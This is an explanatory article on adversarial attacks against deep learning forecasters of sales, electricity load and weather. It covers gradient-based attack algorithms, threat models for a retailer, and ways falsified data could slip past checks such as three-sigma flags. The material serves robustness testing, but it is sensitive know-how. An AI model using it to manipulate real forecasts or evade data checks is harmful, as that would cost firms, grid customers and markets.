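# Adversarial robustness of deep learning forecasters in economics and supply chains

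## How a small change to the data can move a forecast

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a model's output stays the same when someone deliberately alters its input. The idea comes from image recognition, and most research on it still concerns images. It matters to forecasting because firms, traders and grid operators use deep neural networks to predict demand, prices and sales, and commit money based on the predictions. These networks pass their inputs through many layers of simple calculations, with weights fitted to past data. Someone who can alter a few of the inputs may be able to shift the prediction, and the resulting order or trade, much further than random errors of the same size would.

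### What goes in and what comes out

A forecaster predicts future values from past values, and often from other data too. *Deep Time-Series Forecasting in 10 Years* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the task with two lengths. The window is the number of past observations the model takes in, and the horizon is the number of future steps it predicts. A shop might use the last 30 days of sales to predict the next seven.

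The other data are covariates, meaning any input that is not the history of the forecast series itself. *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (Yoon, Park and colleagues, 2022) gives price and promotion as examples for a sales series. *Chronos-2* (2025), which introduces a pretrained forecaster of that name, separates covariates that a firm observes only up to the present, such as customer counts, from those whose future values it already knows, such as holidays. *Chronos-2* (2026), a later paper on the same model, finds that its retail sales forecasts are closer to actual sales and less spread out when they use promotions, customer traffic and holidays. But each covariate also adds a column that somebody could alter.

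A point forecast gives a single number for each future step. A probabilistic forecast gives a distribution, often as quantiles. The outcome should fall below the 10% quantile one time in ten, and between the 10% and 90% quantiles eight times in ten. A buyer who keeps safety stock acts on an upper quantile, so an attacker who changes the data in a way that widens this interval can cost the buyer money even if the middle of the forecast doesn't move.

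The main families of forecaster differ in how they carry information from the window to the output. A recurrent network processes the window one step at a time and keeps a running summary. In the simplest version that Wang and colleagues give, the summary after day *t* is z_t = A·z_{t−1} + b·x_t, where x_t is the day's value, and the forecast for the next day is c·z_t + d. Training fits A, b, c and d. This linear form is a state-space model, which newer state-space forecasters extend to process long windows in parallel. Applying a nonlinear function to the right-hand side of the equation for z_t gives a classic recurrent network. The LSTM and the GRU, the two best-known kinds, add gates that control what the summary keeps. A convolutional network slides short filters along the window to detect local patterns. A transformer relates every time step in the window directly to every other.

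Pretrained forecasters, also called time-series foundation models, span these designs. A developer trains one on many kinds of series, and a user then applies it to a new series without further training. *TimesFM-3* (Jain and Sen, 2026) reports that firms in retail, finance, manufacturing and other fields have adopted them since 2024.

DLinear, a forecaster made of only two linear layers, can match or beat transformers on standard benchmarks, according to *A Controlled Comparison of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Financial Forecasting* (2026). *Think Before You Forecast* (2026) also describes linear and state-space models as rivals to transformers, with much less computation. The arithmetic of a linear forecaster, shown below, is therefore relevant to models that compete with transformers.

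People act on all of these outputs. A retailer decides how many units of each item to buy and which warehouse to put them in. A manufacturer sets next week's production schedule, a trader buys or sells, and a grid operator decides how much power to generate. They usually commit the money before the true value is known.

### Perturbation, norm and gradient

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the input, chosen to move the output as far as possible or towards a value the attacker wants. If x is the original window and δ the list of changes, the forecaster receives x + δ. The size of δ is usually measured with a norm. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) names three common ones. The L∞ or max norm is the largest single change, the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of squared changes, and the L0 norm is the number of values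 changed. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the limit on the chosen norm.

The choice of norm affects which changes to the data count as small. Suppose one attacker changes a single day's sales by 10 units and another changes each of 30 days by 2. The first change is five times as large by the max norm (10 against 2), but one-thirtieth as large by the L0 norm (1 day against 30). By the L2 norm the two are nearly equal, at 10 and about 11. Which change should count as small in practice depends on who has access to the data and what a clerk or a filter would notice.

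The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each input, each giving the change in the forecast per unit change in that input. For a small δ, the forecast changes by roughly the sum of slope times change over all inputs. To raise the forecast as much as possible under a max-norm budget, the attacker moves every input by the full ε, up where the slope is positive and down where it is negative. The forecast then rises by about ε times the sum of the absolute slopes. Software that trains neural networks already computes slopes of this kind, and many attack algorithms repeat this one step.

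Spammers were altering emails to get past filters long before deep learning. Yuan, He and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples*, credit Biggio and colleagues with the first gradient-based attacks, on older classifiers and a neural network. The current wave of research began when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that changes hardly visible to a person could make an image classifier give the wrong answer. When they added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to images of handwritten digits (on pixels that run from 0 to 1), the images were barely readable, yet the classifier still got 51% of them right. Deliberately chosen changes about a sixteenth of that size reduced the accuracy of the digit-reading networks to 0%. Theoretical work continues, most recently with *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial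 Perturbations* (2026).

### Thirty days of sales

Suppose a forecaster predicts tomorrow's sales as a weighted sum of sales over the past 30 days, with 20 weights of 0.1 and 10 weights of −0.1. If sales have been flat at 100, the positive weights add 200, the negative weights subtract 100, and the forecast is 100.

Suppose an attacker can change each day's figure by at most 2 units. The gradient of a linear forecaster is its list of weights, so to raise the forecast, the attacker adds 2 on the 20 days with positive weights and subtracts 2 on the 10 days with negative ones. Each change raises the forecast by 0.2, so all 30 raise it by 6, to 106. Reversing the changes lowers it to 94. No other changes within the 2-unit limit would move the forecast further.

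Random errors of the same size usually move the forecast much less. If each day's figure is off by +2 or −2 on an independent coin toss, each error still moves the forecast by 0.2, but some move it up and others down, so most of the movement cancels. The variances add to 30 × 0.2² = 1.2, so the standard deviation is about 1.1. Random errors would produce the attacker's result of 106 only if all thirty had the same signs as the attacker's changes, which happens about once in a billion tries.

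Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made this argument in general form in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. With *n* inputs, an average weight size of *m* and a limit of ε on the change to each input, a change chosen to have the largest effect moves the output by ε·m·n (here 2 × 0.1 × 30). Zero-mean noise doesn't move the output on average, and the typical effect of independent noise grows only with the square root of *n*, so the gap widens as inputs are added. With equal-sized weights, the chosen change has exactly √n times the typical effect of the noise, or about 5.5 times for thirty days. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved a matching result for classifiers in *Robustness of classifiers*. The random noise needed to change a label is larger than the worst-case change by a factor of about the square root of the number of inputs, and this also holds for nonlinear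 models if the boundary between classes does not curve too sharply.

The attacker can move the forecast by 1.2 by changing only six well-chosen days of the thirty-day window, which is more than noise on all thirty days typically moves it.

A plain 30-day average has no negative weights, only weights of 1/30, so a budget of 2 can move its forecast by only 2. But an average of past values always lags behind a trend. To project growth forward, a linear forecaster has to subtract older sales from recent ones, and those opposing signs let the attacker move the forecast by 6. Some of the exposure is therefore unavoidable if a forecaster is to follow the data.

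### What deep networks add

The example applies directly to linear recurrent and state-space forecasters, because unrolling the formula above gives a fixed weight, c·Aᵏ·b, on the value from *k* days before the latest one. In a nonlinear network, the effect of a small change depends on the window of data, so the same network's forecast may move little in a quiet month and a lot just before a holiday. A tester therefore has to search for the worst change on many windows, because the result for one is a poor guide to the result for another.

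Deep forecasters also use more inputs. Thirty days of sales with four covariates gives 150 inputs, compared with 30 for sales alone. If the slopes keep the same average size, the largest change an attacker can make to the forecast grows fivefold, while the typical effect of noise grows by a factor of about 2.2.

A deep network can amplify a small change in the data as it passes through the layers. *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting Models* (Liu, Liu and Jiang, 2022) gives an upper bound on how far altered sensor readings can move the numbers in a network's last layer. The bound multiplies one factor for each layer, which depends on the size of the weights, the activation function and the number of neighbouring sensors. If each factor is 2, the bound for four layers allows the change to grow up to sixteenfold, though a real network may amplify it much less.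 A change can also carry over from one step of a forecast to the next. A recurrent model that predicts one day at a time feeds each prediction back in as the next input, so a shifted forecast for the first day becomes part of the data for the second.

Early explanations blamed nonlinearity for neural networks' vulnerability to attack. Goodfellow and colleagues argued the opposite, that common networks are vulnerable because their designers keep them close to linear to make them easier to train. Unlike a linear model, a deep network can at least in principle give nearly constant output around familiar data and still respond to changes elsewhere, but ordinary training does not require this.

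On real data, deliberately chosen changes can harm forecasts more than random ones, but the difference varies by model and dataset. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting*, altered 96-step windows by 2% of each dataset's mean and compared the damage with that from random noise of the same intensity. For TimeGPT, a pretrained forecaster, the mean squared error on daily exchange rates was 0.256 with clean data, 0.329 with noise and 0.578 under attack. On one electricity-transformer dataset, the corresponding errors were 0.059, 0.059 and 0.060. For a smaller network on exchange rates, noise did slightly more harm than the attack. The attack used only the model's outputs and steered forecasts towards a random sequence, so other changes of the same size might do more harm even where this attack had little effect.

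An average error can also hide large changes in the forecast for particular hours. *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning for Multivariate Time Series Regression* (Mode and Hoque, 2020) applied two attacks developed for images to forecasts of a household's power use. The stronger attack raised the typical error of a convolutional network by 25.9%, but it lowered the forecast for one hour from 2.10 to 0.37 kilowatts and raised another from 4.51 to 6.94. A supplier planning generation from these forecasts would have too little power in the first hour and too much in the second.

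### Attacks, real changes and ordinary error

A forecast should change when demand changes. If customers really do buy 2 more units every day, all thirty figures rise by 2 and the forecast correctly goes to 102. The attacker also changes each figure by 2, but demand is still 100 and the forecast goes to 106. A robust forecast can still respond to the data, but its response stays in proportion when the records change and demand does not.

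In an intermediate case, described in *Optimal Attack against Autoregressive Models by Manipulating the Environment* (2019), the attacker leaves the records alone and slightly changes the process that produces them, so every observation is true. Similarly, a rival could buy up a shop's stock to make demand look strong, and the shop would find nothing wrong if it checked its figures against the till receipts.

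Forecasts also have ordinary error, which occurs even when no data has been altered. If the clean forecast is 100 units and 104 sell, the error is 4. If an attacker had pushed that forecast up to 106, the error would have been 2, so the attack would have made the forecast more accurate. The distance an attack moves a forecast (here, 6 units) is therefore different from the forecast's error, and a test that reports only one of them can mislead.

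Attacks also differ in timing. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses "evasion" for attacks that alter the inputs of a model already in use, and "poisoning" for attacks at the training stage, most often on the training data. In the example, evasion changes the thirty sales figures but not the thirty weights. Poisoning changes the older records used to fit the weights, so that the forecaster later gives a wrong answer even when the sales figures it receives are unaltered.

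### The missing future value

Someone attacking a forecasting model does not know the correct answer, because tomorrow's sales have not happened yet. Liu and colleagues single this out as what distinguishes attacks on forecasting from attacks on classification, where someone who alters a photograph of a panda knows that it still shows a panda and can push the model away from that answer. In their untargeted attacks, Zhang and colleagues use the model's own clean forecast in place of the true value and push the new forecast away from it. The TimeGPT study instead picks a false forecast, a random sequence, and steers the model towards it. Neither method needs the true value, but the attacker cannot be sure that moving the forecast will make it less accurate. Studies that use the true future value to compute the attack give the attacker information nobody would have. Mode and Hoque describe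 their gradient as taken at the correct label, and their figures need to be read with that in mind.

The other difference favours the defender. A forecast of tomorrow's sales can be checked against the actual figure a day later, whereas nobody may ever check the label a model gives a photograph. If the forecast was 106 and the shop sold 100, the error of 6 is visible, and a run of errors in the same direction is hard to attribute to chance. This assumes that the attacker cannot also alter the reported sales.

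The window also moves as new values arrive. *INTARG* (Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues, 2026) attacks a streaming system in which each new observation replaces the oldest. In the 30-day example, a falsified figure would then be used in thirty forecasts, with a different weight each day. A figure raised by 2 because its weight was positive may have a negative weight the next day and pull the forecast down. An attacker who can rewrite the whole history can correct for this every night, but one who can change each figure only once, as it comes in, has to compromise between the forecasts that will use it. If the firm also refits its model on the same records, as operators of live traffic forecasters may do every hour, the falsified figures become training data for the next model, which turns the evasion attack into a poisoning attack.

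## Deciding who could alter the data, and by how much

A tester cannot try every possible change to a forecaster's inputs, and nobody could make most of them. Testing therefore starts with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, what the attacker knows about the forecaster, which data the attacker can reach, and how far the attacker can change it. For a forecaster that draws on many sources, the simplest method is to list the sources and ask who can write to each one, what they would have to spend or risk to change it, what they would gain, and which checks the altered figures would have to pass.

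In a suspected case of data tampering in Paris, an anonymous user of Polymarket, a site for betting on future events, bet $119 that the city's temperature would pass the equivalent of 64°F on April 15, according to Michigan Public's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026). A sensor at Charles de Gaulle Airport recorded an unusual spike that day, and the bettor made $21,398. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that the French weather service filed a complaint of tampering after its technicians inspected the station. Police were still investigating in late April. Users of betting forums suspected that someone had used a lighter or a cordless hairdryer on the sensor. If they were right, the attacker needed only a cheap device and access to the sensor, and gained about 180 times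 the stake. The bet depended on one reading. No other station in the area recorded the spike, so a comparison with a second sensor would have exposed it.

Readings similar to those behind that bet feed forecasts of electricity and retail demand, though the bet itself involved no forecaster. The possible gain from altering such readings is also growing. Gil (2026), in *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co*, reports that weather and climate trading on Kalshi, a rival betting site, is on pace for $1.1 billion a year.

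### A threat model for a retailer

The table below covers a hypothetical grocery chain that forecasts daily sales of each item in each store. A real retailer would fill in the table from its own contracts, access logs and data checks.

| Data source | Who can write to it | Cost of a change | Possible gain | Checks it must pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales records | Store managers, IT staff, an intruder | Little effort, but a risk of dismissal or prosecution | A manager gets more stock or an easier target | Match with till receipts, card payments and stock counts |
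| Sales records, through real purchases | Any customer, including a rival or supplier | Price of the goods, less resale value | A rival leaves the chain overstocked; a supplier gets a bigger order | None, unless the chain limits purchases per customer |
| Promotion calendar | The chain's buyers, and suppliers who submit offers online | A few minutes | A supplier gets a bigger order | Approval by one buyer |
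| Competitors' prices, collected from websites | The competitors | Sales lost or made at the false price | The chain orders too much or too little | A limit on daily price changes |
| Weather forecast | The provider, or someone who breaks into its systems | High for an outsider | Profit for a trader who anticipates the orders | Range limits; a second provider, if the chain pays for one |
| Customer counts from door sensors | Anyone in the store | Almost nothing | Small | Ratio of customers to receipts |
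| Holiday calendar | Head office | Almost nothing | Small | Any public calendar |

The promotion calendar should probably come first on this chain's list of inputs that someone could alter. A supplier can overstate a planned promotion in a few minutes and profits directly from the larger order, and only one buyer could stop it. The door sensors are just as easy to fool, but few people would gain from it. False sales records would also poison the model when the chain next refits it. A trading firm's list would include other traders' orders and published news, which outsiders routinely write.

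The attacker's goal also affects the test. An untargeted attack makes the forecast wrong in any way, while a targeted attack moves it to a chosen value. The supplier in the table has a goal between these two, because it wants a higher forecast but has no specific value in mind. A tester should therefore look for the data changes that raise the forecast the most.

The remaining entry is the attacker's knowledge of the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker uses the model's parameters and gradients. A black-box attacker has neither, and must query the forecaster or train a surrogate model to stand in for it. A retailer that uses a pretrained forecaster with published weights should assume a white-box attacker, since anyone can download the model.

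### False data from outside

Electricity grid operators decide a day ahead which generators to run, using forecasts of demand (the load) that depend heavily on temperature data, often from an outside service. Chen, Tan and Zhang studied an attacker who can change only those temperatures, by at most a fixed number of degrees at each time step, in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks* (2019). They trained three networks (a feed-forward network, a simple recurrent network and an LSTM) on Swiss hourly load from 2015 to 2017.

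Chen and colleagues test two attackers, neither of which knows the forecaster's parameters. One trains a surrogate model on past data. The other queries the real forecaster, raising and lowering each temperature slightly to estimate how the forecast responds. With temperature changes limited to 4°F, the surrogate attack raised the average percentage error from 1.5–1.7% to 9.0–12.7%, and the query attack raised it to 11.7–13.1%. Even changes of 1°F moved the recurrent network's forecast by more than 500 megawatts in some hours, on a load that normally runs between 6,500 and 9,500 megawatts. However, the surrogate was trained on the same data as its target, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that less or different data could weaken the attack.

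They then ran the altered forecasts through a simulated power system with seven generators. When the attacker lowered the forecast, the operator scheduled too few generators. Over ten weeks, with a 4°F limit, the system had to cut off some customers on 27% of days under the surrogate attack and 31% under the query attack. On 86% to 90% of days, load rose or fell faster than the scheduled generators could follow. The study doesn't report these figures for unaltered forecasts, so some of the failures may come from the simplified system. When the attacker raised the forecast, the system wasted money. With larger temperature changes, the extra cost on some days was four to five times the normal hourly operating cost of about $72,000.

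These networks had only three or four layers, so their error figures are a poor guide to how a current load forecaster would perform. The threat model is still relevant, because an operator that buys its weather data still depends on the seller's security.

Neural networks now produce weather forecasts too, so an attacker can act one step earlier by altering the observations used to make them. In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) attacked GenCast, Google's weather model. Such models start from an estimate of the current atmosphere on a global grid, which weather agencies assemble from satellite, ground station, balloon, aircraft and ship data. The attacker controls one of roughly a hundred weather satellites and has the model's weights, which developers of leading weather models generally publish.

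The attacker may increase the noise in the grid by at most 0.25% of the standard deviation of the background error, which is the gap between a short-range forecast and the final estimate for the same moment. Imgrund and colleagues consider this limit cautious because an average satellite accounts for more than 1% of the total observation error.

The attack targeted forecasts for 100 populous places, each at a random time in 2022, by altering the data from two days earlier. On average, increasing the noise by about 0.08% was enough to produce a false forecast of extreme wind or heat, and less than 0.05% was enough for extreme rain. At the full 0.25%, the attack added 24.6°C to the forecast temperature and 221 millimetres to twelve hours of rain. It could also hide real events, as in a rerun of Hurricane Katrina where the altered forecast no longer showed the storm hitting New Orleans. A statistical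 test based on the exact normal error would have caught only about 3% of the false wind and heat forecasts, and 0.2% of the false rain forecasts.

A forecast 24.6°C too warm would alarm any meteorologist on duty, but a power trader could profit from an error of two or three degrees, which takes a smaller change to the data and is harder to notice. Imgrund and colleagues altered the finished grid, whereas someone who controls a satellite can alter only raw readings, which agencies then blend with other data. Agencies also keep issuing new forecasts, so the attacker would have to keep altering the readings until somebody acted on a false forecast. Without the model's weights, even a thousand queries, which is few for a black-box attack, would take about 500 days at one forecast every twelve hours.

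### Missing data

Someone who intercepts messages between a sensor and a firm may find it easier to block a reading than to falsify it, since a false reading has to go back into a message that looks genuine. Xu and Teng (2023), in *Availability Adversarial Attack and Countermeasures for Deep Learning-based Load Forecasting*, let an attacker block any of six weather inputs to a forecaster of a city's hourly load. They did not let the attacker block the date and time, which the operator can verify. The attacker's budget is the number of inputs it may block at once.

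The damage from missing data depends on how the firm fills the gaps. Xu and Teng tried replacing missing values with zero and with the input's average, and zero changed the forecast more. They had scaled each weather input to run from 0 to 1, so replacing a missing temperature from a hot afternoon with zero gives the network the lowest temperature in the data.

Blocking more than three inputs added little, and an attacker free to block all six usually did best by blocking three. For some hours, no combination of blocked inputs lowered the forecast. Xu and Teng also compared blocking with false values, using the average to fill the gaps left by blocked inputs. Blocking consistently lowered the forecast further than false values did. It raised the forecast as much as false values did only when those values were within about a tenth of each input's range from the true ones.

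The network was small, and this 2023 result is also too old to show how vulnerable current forecasters are. But the test is easy to repeat. Each of the six inputs is either blocked or not, which gives only 64 combinations, so a tester can run all of them for each forecast, using the firm's actual gap-filling rule.

### True records of a manipulated market

The rival who buys up a shop's stock leaves every record true. *Optimal Attack against Autoregressive Models by Manipulating the Environment*, from 2019, treats such attacks as a control problem, like steering a vehicle on limited fuel. At each step *t* the attacker pushes the real quantity by an amount u_t, choosing the pushes to minimise

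Σ (forecast − target)² + λ Σ u_t².

The first sum measures how far the forecasts are from what the attacker wants, and the second measures what the pushes cost the attacker. A higher λ means that pushes are more expensive. Each push also changes later values of the series, so the attacker has to plan several steps ahead.

Planning made a large difference in one simulation, where the attacker wanted forecasts of an oscillating series to swing half as far. The average total, where lower is better for the attacker, was 133.9 with no attack and 11.5 with a planned attack. It was 1,492 when the attacker looked only one step ahead, because the forecasts moved further and further from the target. In another simulation, an attacker who had to estimate both the process and the forecaster by watching them had a total of 4.20, against 1.43 for one who already knew both.

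The study's economic example uses the growth of US gross national product from 1947 to 1991. The attacker wants forecasts of growth in the last quarter of the simulation to be close to 1%. Planning reduces the total cost by more than half, but λ is very low. In the run that the paper plots, the attacker at one point raises quarterly growth by 5.9 percentage points, which no trader could do. The forecast for the last quarter comes to 0.84%, but the forecaster's long-run prediction is already about 0.76%.

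These results are also historical, and they come from forecasters that mostly take a weighted sum of a few past values. The formula is still useful to a tester who measures the attacker's expense in money. In the earlier example of thirty days of sales, a rival can add sales but cannot remove them, so only the 20 days with positive weights can be used to raise the forecast. Buying 2 extra units on each of those days, or 40 units in total, raises the forecast from 100 to 104. If the rival loses $3 on each unit after reselling it, it loses $120 to make the shop order four units too many. The attack makes sense only if the purchases affect a much larger order, for example if the chain uses one store's sales to plan for all its stores.

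### Setting the budget

Researchers usually start by limiting how much an attacker can change each value. Chen and colleagues, for example, allowed 4°F. A second limit is on how many values the attacker can change. Someone who can falsify one store's weekend figures can change far fewer values than someone with access to the whole database, even if both can change each figure by the same amount.

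The size of the allowed change should also depend on how much the series normally varies. A change of ten units would stand out in milk sales that range from 98 to 102 cartons a day, but not in umbrella sales that range from 0 to 300. Dividing the change by each series' standard deviation accounts for this. The background error in the GenCast study is a better measure still, because it excludes variation that the weather agency can already predict. The equivalent for a retailer is the spread of the forecaster's ordinary errors. Percentage limits work badly for slow-selling items because they allow no change on a day with zero sales, when a clerk could easily enter one false sale.

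Some changes are small enough to fit within a size limit but physically impossible. *Forecasting Fails* (Arif, Chen and colleagues, 2025) built several physical limits into an attack on FourCastNet, another neural weather model. The attacker may change only chosen variables, such as surface temperature, within a chosen region, and the attack penalises unrealistic values and abrupt jumps between neighbouring points. Without the penalty on jumps, the altered area showed up as a patch on the map. Changing only temperature could still pull a 24-hour forecast towards the conditions of four days later. The evidence is a handful of maps, and the attacker had full access to the model.

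The study also cites an earlier finding that random noise hardly affects FourCastNet. That finding concerns the average of many noisy forecasts, and averaging cancels much of the change that noise causes in each one. A fair comparison would be between the attack and single noisy forecasts, with noise the same size as the attack's changes.

Sales figures are usually whole numbers, cannot exceed the stock in the shop, and have to agree with the accounts. In the thirty-day example, suppose the shop's accountant checks total sales against the money received. The attacker can no longer change the total but can still move sales between days. Taking 2 units from each of the ten days with negative weights and adding 1 unit to each of the other twenty leaves the total unchanged and raises the forecast by 4, compared with 6 without the check.

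### Can a false sales figure be imperceptible?

Papers on adversarial attacks often call their changes imperceptible, a term from image research for changes that a person looking at the picture would not notice. The term still means something for weather maps, which meteorologists do look at, but almost nothing for sales figures. Nobody can see that 102 ought to be 100, and in a chain with thousands of items in hundreds of stores, nobody looks at most of the figures anyway. Chen and colleagues point out that their altered temperatures look similar to the originals on a plot, but an operator under attack would not have the originals to compare them with.

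A better limit is the largest change that would pass the firm's existing checks. Suppose the shop's daily sales average 100 with a standard deviation of 5, and its software flags any day more than three standard deviations from the average. An attacker can then record 115 on every day with a positive weight and 85 on every day with a negative one. No day is flagged, and the forecast goes to 145. Also checking the standard deviation of the whole month would catch this, because it would be about 14 instead of 5.

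The size of normal revisions sets a much smaller limit on false changes. Recorded sales change later as customers return goods and stores upload late figures. If these corrections are usually about 1 unit a day, a false change of 1 unit looks like another correction. Changing all thirty days by this amount moves the forecast by 3, compared with 45 for changes that only have to avoid the software's flag.

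Both tests are worth running. The test with the smaller budget measures the harm from changes that nobody would question even if they looked, and the test with the larger budget measures the harm from changes that the firm's current checks let through. A robustness figure means little unless the tester explains how they chose ε.

When the attacker has to pay for each change to the data, as with real purchases, the budget should be a sum of money. The tester then looks for the largest shift in the forecast that costs the attacker less than it brings in. To do this, the tester has to estimate the attacker's gain, which is often the least certain entry in the table, so it is safer to try several estimates.

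### Could the attacker do something worse?

An intruder with full control of the retailer's systems could change orders or redirect payments, and so has little reason to work out which thirty sales figures to adjust. Better access controls would do more good here than a more robust forecaster. The common objection that anyone who can alter a firm's data could do more damage directly is mostly right in this case, but it is weaker for employees with limited access. A store manager may be able to correct sales records but not place orders, and a slightly high sales figure looks like a miscount, whereas a false order can be traced to whoever placed it.

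Attackers who can alter a forecaster's outside data usually have no better way to do harm. A person standing next to an airport sensor, or an intruder in a weather company's computers, has no access to a grid operator's generator schedule, so changing the forecast may be their only way to influence it. A government that controls a satellite has other ways to harm a rival, but most are easier to notice.

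How easily an operator notices blocked data depends on how much the attacker blocks. An attacker who can cut a connection could cut it completely, but the operator would notice at once and could switch to a backup. Three missing weather readings look like ordinary equipment trouble, and the gap-filling rule fills them in automatically.

A rival who buys up stock needs no access to the shop's systems, so the objection does not apply in its usual form. The test is instead whether the rival could do more harm by spending the same money another way. The rival who lost $120 to make a shop order four extra units would probably have done better to cut its own prices.

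## Computing the most harmful change to the input

Once the threat model and budget are set, a tester has to find the allowed change that does the most harm. For a forecaster that takes a weighted sum, the signs of the weights give the answer directly. For a deep network, the slopes change as the inputs change, so testers use algorithms that repeatedly compute the slopes and adjust the inputs. These searches often find a very harmful change but don't prove that it is the worst one, so the harm they find is a lower limit on the harm an attacker could do.

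### What the search maximises

Zhang and colleagues write untargeted and targeted attacks as a single problem. The attacker looks for the change δ, within the set S of changes that the budget allows, that maximises

σ · L(f(x + δ), y).

Here f is the forecaster, x is the original window, y is a reference forecast, and L is a distance measure such as mean squared error. The search uses σ = +1 in an untargeted attack to push the forecast away from y, and σ = −1 in a targeted attack to pull the forecast towards a y that the attacker has chosen.

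The set S can combine several limits. Zhang and colleagues limit both the share of time steps that the attacker may change and the size of each change. They multiply the size limit by the variance of the window, which allows larger changes to volatile series. But variance is in squared units, so the allowed change depends on the unit of measurement. If daily sales have a standard deviation of 5 cartons, a setting of 0.25 allows a change of 6.25 cartons, but if the same sales are counted in dozens of cartons, it allows a change of only about half a carton. Testers who use this method should multiply by the standard deviation instead.

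An untargeted attack uses the forecaster's own clean forecast as y because the future value is unknown. This is reasonable because the firm would have acted on that forecast, so the distance from it measures how far the attack changes the firm's decision. Using the true value would overstate the strength of a real attack. If 104 units were going to sell in the thirty-day example, an attacker who knew this would push the forecast down to 94, for an error of 10. A real attacker, who doesn't know future sales, might push it up to 106, for an error of only 2.

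An attacker who only wants a higher forecast, like the supplier in the threat model, needs no reference, because the search can maximise the forecast itself or its total over the days the order covers.

### One step or many

Goodfellow and colleagues turned their argument about linear models into an attack called the fast gradient sign method:

δ = ε · sign(∇L).

The sign function replaces each slope in the gradient ∇L with +1, −1 or 0. The attack needs one forward and one backward pass through the network. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, stress that Goodfellow and colleagues designed the attack to be fast rather than optimal.

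A small example shows what one step can miss. Let the forecast be

f = 100 + a + 0.25ab,

where a is the change to yesterday's recorded sales and b is the change to a planned discount, in percentage points. Each can be at most 4 in either direction, and the attacker wants a high forecast. The slope for a is 1 + 0.25b, and the slope for b is 0.25a. On the original data a and b are both 0, so the slopes are 1 and 0. A single gradient-sign step raises a by 4, leaves b alone and reaches 104. The discount seems not to matter, because it only has an effect once the sales figure has changed.

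The iterated version takes smaller steps of size α and recomputes the slopes after each one:

δₖ₊₁ = clip(δₖ + α · sign(∇L at x + δₖ)).

The clip function cuts any change larger than ε back to ε. With steps of 1, the search reaches 108 in five steps:

| Step | a | b | Slope for a | Slope for b | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 101 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.5 | 102.5 |
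| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 104.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 1.75 | 1 | 107 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 108 |

The fifth step moved a to 5, and clipping returned it to 4. No allowed change raises f above 108, because f equals 100 + a(1 + 0.25b), which is largest when a and b are both 4.

Projected gradient descent, the standard attack in current tests, generalises this by replacing clipping with projection, which moves any change that exceeds the budget to the nearest change within it. Under a max-norm budget, projection is the same as clipping, while under an L2 budget it scales all the changes down together so that their L2 norm is ε. The attack also usually starts from a random point within the budget.

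Depending on where it starts, the search can stop before it finds the most harmful change. From a = −2 and b = −3, the slopes are 0.25 and −0.5, so a step of 1 leads to a = −1 and b = −4. There the slope for a is 0 and b is already at its limit, so the search stops with the forecast still at 100. The usual remedy is to run the search from several starting points and keep the most harmful change found.

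Repeating the step doesn't always help. Su, Bao and Zhang (2026), in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, attacked TimesNet, a convolutional forecaster, on road traffic data, changing each value by up to 10%. One full step and ten small steps both raised the mean squared error by 85.88%, as would happen if no slope changed sign along the way. Projected gradient descent with a random start raised it by only 59.57%.

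The step size probably explains the weaker result. Ten steps, each a tenth of the budget ε, can move an input by at most ε, so an input that starts at −ε/2 gets no further than +ε/2. If the slopes keep their signs, the average change is only three quarters of the budget. Random starts need enough steps to cross the whole range, which is 2ε wide.

### A search that never starts

When the reference is the forecaster's own forecast, a search that begins at the original data doesn't move at all. The attacker wants to maximise (f(x + δ) − f(x))², whose gradient is

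2 · (f(x + δ) − f(x)) · ∇f.

At δ = 0 the bracket is zero, so every slope is zero and the sign function leaves the input unchanged. A careless tester could mistake this for perfect robustness. The problem doesn't arise when the reference is the true value, because a forecast is almost never exactly right.

*Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017), which uses such attacks to train classifiers, handles the same problem by starting from a small random change d. For a forecast of a single number, the gradient at d is approximately 2(∇f·d)∇f, where ∇f is the list of the forecast's slopes with respect to each input and ∇f·d is the sum of each slope times the change in that input. Since ∇f·d is a single number, one random change is enough to find all the slopes up to a common factor. One round of this calculation was also enough for good performance in the classifier experiments.

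The random start also determines whether the search raises or lowers the forecast. In the two-input example, starting at a = 0.5 and b = −0.3 puts the forecast slightly above 100, and the search then raises it to 108. Starting at a = −0.5 and b = −0.3 puts it slightly below 100, and the search lowers it to 92, with a = −4 and b = 4. Both results are 8 units from the clean forecast, but the high forecast leaves the shop with unsold stock and the low one leaves it with empty shelves. A tester who cares about the difference should run one search to maximise the forecast itself and another to minimise it, which also avoids the zero gradient in this example.

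### Choosing a false forecast

A targeted attack needs a false forecast to aim at. Zhang and colleagues build theirs from the clean forecast, using the formula

y(t) = a · ŷ(t) + c(t),

where ŷ(t) is the clean forecast for day *t*, a is now a scaling factor and c(t) is an amount to add on that day. The table applies it to a four-day forecast of 100, 102, 104 and 106 units.

| Target | Setting | False forecast |
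|---|---|---|
| Scaling | a = 1.1, c = 0 | 110, 112.2, 114.4, 116.6 |
| Flipping | a = −1, c = 206 | 106, 104, 102, 100 |
| Drifting | a = 1, c = 2t | 102, 106, 110, 114 |
| Shifting one part | a = 1, c = 10 on day 3 only | 100, 102, 114, 106 |

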